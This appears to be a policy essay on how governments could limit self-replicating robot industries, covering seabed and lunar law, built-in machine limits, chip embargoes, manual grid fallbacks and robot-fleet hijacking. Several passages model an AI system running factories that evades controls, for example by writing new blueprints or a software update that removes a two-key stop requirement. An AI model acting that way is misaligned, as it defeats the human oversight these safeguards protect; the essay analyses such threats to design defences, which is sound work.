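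The firm's own government would also have strong reasons to intervene. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a case where intervention might fail, in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build human-level AI becomes a world government in practice. To keep the power to intervene, a government would have to use it while the company still needed its permits, land and courts.

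### The seabed and the Moon

About half of the world's seabed lies outside any country's jurisdiction. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, its minerals are the common heritage of mankind, and a company needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority to mine them. About 170 parties have joined the convention, but the US hasn't. The Authority ended its July 2025 session without agreeing on rules for commercial mining. By then President Trump had ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law. In January 2026 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied under that law to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor for lumps of ore containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The two systems could therefore grant rights to the same seabed.

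The company's collecting machine crawls along the seabed and sends ore up a pipe to a ship. People build and operate the machine and crew the ship, so this is remote-controlled mining rather than an industry that builds itself.

The law treats land on the Moon differently from the resources extracted from it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there, by occupation or any other means. A 1979 agreement treats lunar resources as common heritage, but no major space power has ratified it. Since 2015, American law has let citizens and companies own the resources they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have similar laws. In 2025 the US Department of Energy agreed to buy three litres of lunar helium-3 from the start-up Interlune, for delivery by 2029.

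A company that can't own a crater might still control it by arriving first. The ridges near the lunar south pole that get almost constant sunlight are small, and the Artemis Accords, which the US and about 60 other countries have signed, provide for "safety zones" around operations. Forethought lists other advantages of being first, such as access to scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from mistakes, and material that doesn't need to be launched from Earth.

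The plans of 2026 are far from the self-copying factory that NASA studied in 1980. In February Musk said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, possibly within ten years. In March NASA announced a lunar base costing about $20 billion over seven years. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, has made solar cells from imitation lunar soil and planned to test the process without human operators in 2026. Of the three, only Blue Origin has demonstrated a step towards closure, but its process does not make the machine that produces the cells.

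If such an industry ever grew in space, it could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is available only in space. If a country that produced 90 per cent of the world's output took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, its lead would be no larger, but its rivals could no longer catch up by copying its technology because most of the resources would be taken. Private companies need a government's approval to start, because the Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. Other countries have their best chance to bargain over the terms before governments grant that approval.

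## Choosing safeguards and testing whether they would hold

Governments can attach conditions to any approvals they have yet to grant for mines on Earth or factories in space. They could require machines with built-in limits, restrict the supply of chips, keep people at certain controls, or ban some kinds of industry. Each safeguard needs someone outside the system who would notice if it had failed and can stop the system.

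### Limits inside the machines

Nanotechnology researchers have done the most work on how to limit machines that copy themselves. In 1999 the Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes the technology, held a workshop that led to a set of voluntary guidelines. According to Freitas and Merkle, who helped to draft them, the guidelines recommend designing a machine to depend on signals from outside, to need a fuel or ingredient that doesn't occur in nature, or to stop working after a set date. They also recommend that the machine keep a record of the copies it makes.

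Freitas and Merkle call dependence on outside signals the broadcast architecture. One central computer holds the plans and sends simple instructions to many constructors, which store no plans. Living cells work similarly. DNA in the nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins. Without instructions, a constructor that got loose could build nothing. Freitas and Merkle consider this inherently safe, most clearly when the central computer is large and under direct human control.

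NASA considered something similar for lunar factories. *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen, 1982) describes a design in which every factory draws its electricity from a central supply. A control layer above the factories counts them, corrects copying errors and ends growth when the planned capacity exists. Whoever controlled the central supply could stop all the factories. But the design also makes self-maintenance each factory's most important task, and a factory that pursued that task intelligently might well build its own power supply.

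Biologists already use safeguards that make an organism depend on an ingredient it cannot produce. Freitas and Merkle describe a gut bacterium whose designers removed the gene for making thymidine, a component of DNA. The bacterium can live in the gut, which supplies thymidine, but dies within 72 hours elsewhere. Engineers can also combine safeguards. In one proposal, tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, doubling their number until the surfaces are full. Freitas and Merkle rate this system as very safe because the arms need ready-made parts, power and control signals from outside.

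A limit on copies is harder to get right. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) takes human cells as a model. The caps on the ends of their chromosomes get shorter with each division, which stops most cells after about 50 divisions. But 50 doublings would turn one machine into about 10^15, so a useful limit on generations has to be far lower. A limit of ten generations would allow 2,047 machines, counting the first, if each could make two copies, and 88,573 if each could make three.

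Counters can also break. Suppose one copy in 10,000 is built with a faulty counter and passes the fault on. Among 2,046 copies, the chance of at least one such fault is nearly one in five, and the faulty line keeps growing after the others have stopped. Cancer cells keep dividing in much the same way, by switching on an enzyme that rebuilds the caps on their chromosomes, and Ellery concludes that counters in machines are vulnerable to similar runaway growth.

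To prevent inherited faults, the Foresight guidelines tell designers to encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. Even an error in the description of von Neumann's extra machine D should then be fatal.

| Limit | Main cost | Who would enforce it | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from outside | Work stops whenever the link does | Whoever controls the transmitter | Machines keep building during a test with the link cut |
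| An ingredient from outside | A supplier can fail or raise prices | The supplier | Output continues after stocks should have run out |
| A fixed number of copies | Growth ends at a level chosen in advance | Inspectors who count machines | Inspectors find more machines than the records list |
| An expiry date | Owners must renew or scrap working machines | Whoever issues renewals | Machines run after their date |

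### What changes when AI runs the factory

These limits mostly guard against accidents. A bacterium that lacks thymidine can't work out how to make it, but a capable AI system running a factory could look for a substitute for almost any missing part. It could also write a new blueprint and encrypt it correctly, so it wouldn't have to wait for a lucky copying error.

A more basic problem is that the broadcast architecture stops the constructors from acting alone but does not restrain whoever sends the instructions. In an AI-run factory, that is the AI system. People could send the instructions instead. Freitas and Merkle quote a Space Studies Institute workshop that judged full machine autonomy uneconomic and unnecessary, since people on Earth could do many of the jobs by radio and video. That was reasonable when the alternative was expensive, unreliable software, but once AI can do the work,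 replacing the remote operators would save their wages.

Freitas and Merkle also suggest that less abstract instructions make replicators safer. An instruction to move an arm ten centimetres to the left needs no interpretation, but a replicator told to "double production by June" must decide nearly everything about how to do it. Companies will pay for capable AI because it can act on abstract instructions, so restricting replicators to concrete ones would remove most of the benefit.

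Another approach is to avoid free-roaming replicators, as Drexler and Phoenix recommended in 2004. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposes a fairly large, self-contained factory under central control. The machines inside would be harmless on their own. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) compares a machine taken out of such a factory to a light bulb taken out of its socket.

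This advice is sensible for microscopic machines, but a robot industry already follows it and is no safer. The danger comes from all the industry's machines together, so an equivalent limit would have to prevent any one operator from controlling a complete set of them. Competition authorities could enforce that limit through merger rules, though this would reduce efficiency somewhat. The limit would fail even without a merger if separate owners all handed their plants to the same AI system, so inspectors would need to check which software runs the plants as well as who owns them.

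Record-keeping carries over to factories better than the other design limits, because outsiders can check it against other evidence. The simple humanoid that Denain and Rivière describe has 22 reducers, so a plant that reports building 10,000 robots should have used 220,000 reducers. If its suppliers delivered 260,000, the other 40,000 may be spares or stock, or they may be in about 1,800 unreported robots. The check works only while the plant buys its reducers from outside suppliers. Jacobstein accepts that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most built-in controls, and suggests supporting them with random inspections, compulsory insurance and heavy penalties.

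### Withholding chips and precision parts

*How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, in Science News Explores, reports that the roboticist Hod Lipson isn't worried about runaway copying by today's self-assembling robots, because people have to make their parts. Governments could try to keep robots dependent on people for parts by controlling chips, lithography machines or precision gears.

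Governments have some practice with export controls. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment since 2022. Customs officers and the exporting companies do most of the enforcement, and the companies bear much of the cost in lost sales. Failures can be seen in products, such as the phone Huawei sold in 2023 with a fairly advanced chip that a Chinese plant had made without ASML's best machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, although it hadn't yet made working chips. That same month President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a better chip than the rules had allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue. So a control can fail because the buyer learns to manage without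 the restricted part, or because the government that imposed it changes its mind.

Rising closure weakens supply controls, as it did for the 100-tonne seed factory, and smuggling weakens them further. Suppose an industry used to import 1,000 tonnes of parts a year, and an embargo stops 95 per cent of that but smugglers still deliver the other 50 tonnes. The table shows how many new 100-tonne factories those parts would complete.

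| Closure by mass | Imports per factory (tonnes) | New factories a year from smuggled parts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 5 |
| 96% | 4 | 12 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 500 |
| 100% | 0 | No limit from parts |

The embargo is equally strict in every row. It would barely slow an industry at 99.9 per cent, and by then the remaining imports would probably be small and light, like chips, which are the easiest to smuggle. An embargo also gives the buyer a reason to make the part at home. The warning sign is that imports of a controlled part fall while the number of new factories keeps rising, because this means the industry has found another source, used up a stockpile or redesigned its machines.

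Suppliers could use their leverage while they have it to obtain a more lasting safeguard. A seller of lithography machines or reducers might deliver only to factories that admit inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspections could continue after the buyer no longer needed the supplier, though the buyer would then have less reason to allow them.

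### Keeping people at the controls

In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, the hackers also damaged the equipment that let control rooms operate switches remotely, and the companies ran parts of their grids manually for months afterwards. In December 2016, malware cut power to part of Kyiv, and staff restored it by hand in just over an hour. Partly in response, the US Congress set up a pilot programme in 2019 to study whether grid operators could replace some digital controls with simpler devices, including manual ones.

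Heavy industry has been less able to fall back on manual operation. In March 2019 ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. Its smelters kept running with more manual work, but output at the division that makes shaped aluminium parts fell to about half of normal. The attack cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

Both cases involved outsiders who broke into a system that people already knew how to run. An AI system that normally ran the grid would have the crews' locations and might also control their phones and trucks. A manual fallback against it would need separate communications, vehicles that start without authorization from a server, and switches that software can't override.

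The staff would cost little compared with what Americans spend on electricity. Two posts at each of 500 important substations and power stations, at 4.4 people per post, would take 4,400 people. At $150,000 each, that is $660 million a year, or about 0.13 per cent of the roughly $500 billion spent on electricity. A company would still save money by cutting the posts, since it would rarely need them. A regulator would therefore have to require every company to keep them.

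Crews can lose the ability to restore power without automatic controls even if every post stays filled. A regulator could test this ability by choosing a region without warning, switching off the automatic controls in a few substations with backup supplies ready, and measuring how much of the load the crews could restore in six hours. If the figure fell from one year to the next, the fallback would be failing.

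Governments could also require a person to approve each new robot factory. If a factory takes a year to copy itself and approval adds two weeks, the industry will have 23 per cent fewer factories after ten years than a rival industry without the rule. The rival's lead would keep growing, but slowly. A bigger problem is the number of approvals. Reviewing a thousand factories a year would take about 220 people if each review took five people two weeks. After the number of approvals had doubled another ten times, reviewing them would take more than 200,000 people, and officials would be tempted to let AI systems do it.

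Reviewers can also approve whatever they are shown. The best check is to mix deliberately faulty plans with the real ones and count how many of the faulty ones they approve. If they approve 30 out of 100 plans that contain a serious hidden fault, human review isn't providing much control.

### When one robot can infect another

A fleet of robots that takes orders over a network is easier to stop, but also easier to hijack. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published details of flaws in several four-legged and humanoid robots made by Unitree, one of China's largest robot companies. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, which could then take over others nearby without further action by the attacker. The researchers said they had reported the flaws to Unitree months earlier, but the company had stopped replying. After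 they published, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

This is a kind of replication, although only the software spreads. If each infected robot took over one more every hour, the attacker would control a fleet of 20,000 in less than 15 hours, without building or buying any robots.

In May 2025, members of a US House committee asked federal agencies to investigate Unitree after researchers found an undocumented remote-access service in one of its robot dogs. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Most of the act's other duties apply from December 2027.

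Competition weakens this safeguard less than most, because owners don't want thieves to control their robots. Giving each robot its own secret key, paying outsiders to attack the fleet and sending updates quickly all cost money, but they protect the buyer's property. But buyers can't easily tell a secure robot from an insecure one, so a careless maker can still win customers with lower prices unless a regulator or insurer sets a standard.

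A command that stops the whole fleet needs particular care, because it is the one an attacker would most want to control. One solution is to require keys from two separate organisations for any fleet-wide command and to fit each robot with a physical off switch for emergencies. Neither helps much if the AI system that runs the fleet also writes the robots' software updates, because it could write one that removes the two-key requirement. The keys would have to be held by people who can check what an update does without relying on that system.

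A useful test is to let an outside team take over one robot and record how many others it reaches, how long the owner takes to notice, and what share of the fleet stops on command when the network is down. A maker that has never run such a test has no evidence that its stop command would work in an attack.

### What current rules cover

Governments have been considering limits on self-replicating machines for more than 20 years but have adopted few. Freitas and Merkle report that the House version of a 2003 American nanotechnology bill ordered a study of whether self-replicating nanoscale machines needed safety standards. The final law instead ordered a study of whether molecules could assemble themselves into materials and devices, a much narrower question that left out safety. Freitas and Merkle wanted national and international law to ban replicators that weren't inherently safe, meaning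 any that could evolve or that competed with living things for resources. Taken literally, this ban would apply to far more than runaway microbes. It would include a robot industry that covered farmland with solar panels, because the panels would compete with crops for land and sunlight.

More recent statements use the word "replication" but mean software.

- In May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul that severe AI risks could include systems that replicate and adapt without human approval.
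- The EU's AI Act mentions models "making copies of themselves" in its introductory text, as one of the risks from the most capable general-purpose models.
- Scientists from China and Western countries, meeting in Beijing in 2024, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which its organisers launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, gives self-replication as one example of what governments might prohibit. It asks for an international agreement by the end of 2026, and there was little sign of one by early October.
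- California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. It doesn't mention factories.

None of these texts would clearly apply to an AI system that ran a thousand robot factories without copying its own program. The Beijing wording comes closest, because new chip plants would eventually let more copies run, but it would apply only to the copies, not the plants.

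The rules for physical machines have the opposite gap. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, a machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must stay within its defined task and space. This protects people working near a robot, but a robot whose defined task is to build other robots would still comply.

The ordinary permit rules for mines, factories and power plants apply to automated sites too, and in practice they may be the most useful law available. But officials grant permits one site at a time, so fifty applications could together describe a complete self-replicating industry without any one official having a reason to notice. Legislators could fix this fairly cheaply by requiring applicants to name the automated plants that will supply their equipment or buy their output, and by having one office map the connections.

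The wording of any new law would determine which machines it covered. Jacobstein defines an autonomous replicator as a single device that contains both the machinery and the instructions to build another like itself. That definition suits a microscopic robot, but it would exclude a factory that bought its gears from another automated factory. A law about industry would need to measure closure across a whole group of plants and set the threshold well below 100 per cent, so that it took effect before the controls on parts became useless.

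### Whether restraint can survive competition

Binder doubts that bans on robot factories would hold. If one American state bans the robots, the factories will go to the next state. If the United States gives them up and China doesn't, China will gain a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to a ban, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology. The temptation would never go away, and Binder writes that "someone would say yes." Ellery also considers it unrealistic to expect people to give up something so useful.

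Jacobstein has a related worry that strict treaty rules would leave the countries that obey them weaker than those that don't. A ban that is 99.99 per cent effective still leaves the 0.01 per cent who ignore it, and with self-replicating machines a small start can be enough. His example of a failed treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then violated by running a huge secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

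But states have restrained some valuable technologies for a long time. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Nearly every country has stopped making CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. When emissions of one of them rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after they published their findings. In 1974, biologists postponed some recombinant DNA experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. According to Jacobstein, privately funded researchers in the US kept submitting their plans for review even though they didn't have to, and officials relaxed the rules as experience accumulated.

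These cases had advantages that a robot industry may lack. Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to make, CFCs had affordable substitutes, and the DNA researchers gave up some time but not much money. A robot industry could run on common materials, and its owners would earn more the longer they ignored the rules. But in one respect it would be easier to control than gene editing or secret germ weapons, because satellites can detect mines, power plants and factories, which are large and hot and take months to build.

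Suppose that a country breaks an agreement and secretly starts an industry 0.1 per cent the size of its rivals', which stay the same size. If the industry doubles every year and inspectors notice it at 1 per cent, they will find it after 3.3 years and have another 6.6 years to respond before it catches up. If it doubles every six months, they will have only 3.3 years to respond. The same calculation applies to Binder's small permissive country. That country would also need chips, machine tools and probably AI models from larger countries at the start, and any of them could refuse. "Someone" would therefore have to be a country with a large industry of its own, or one backed by a powerful supplier.

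Competition also makes some safeguards much harder to sustain than others. A rule that made robots and computing 10 per cent more expensive would lengthen a doubling time of 0.88 years by about two days, according to an interpolation between the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Secure keys, records of parts and physical off switches should all add less than 10 per cent to the price. But few countries would accept a two-year wait for every new plant, and the slower growth that followed, if a rival had no such rule. Binder's argument is therefore strong against a total ban or slow permits, but weak against cheap conditions that every maker could meet.

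Safeguards would be hardest to enforce against the United States or China, because neither would need much from a smaller country and nobody could easily force either to stop. An agreement between them would have to cover legal factories as well as secret ones. If both had large automated industries under agreed limits and one openly abandoned the limits, it could have twice the other's capacity within a year. Inspectors would therefore need to report within weeks, and each side would need a response it could carry out just as quickly.
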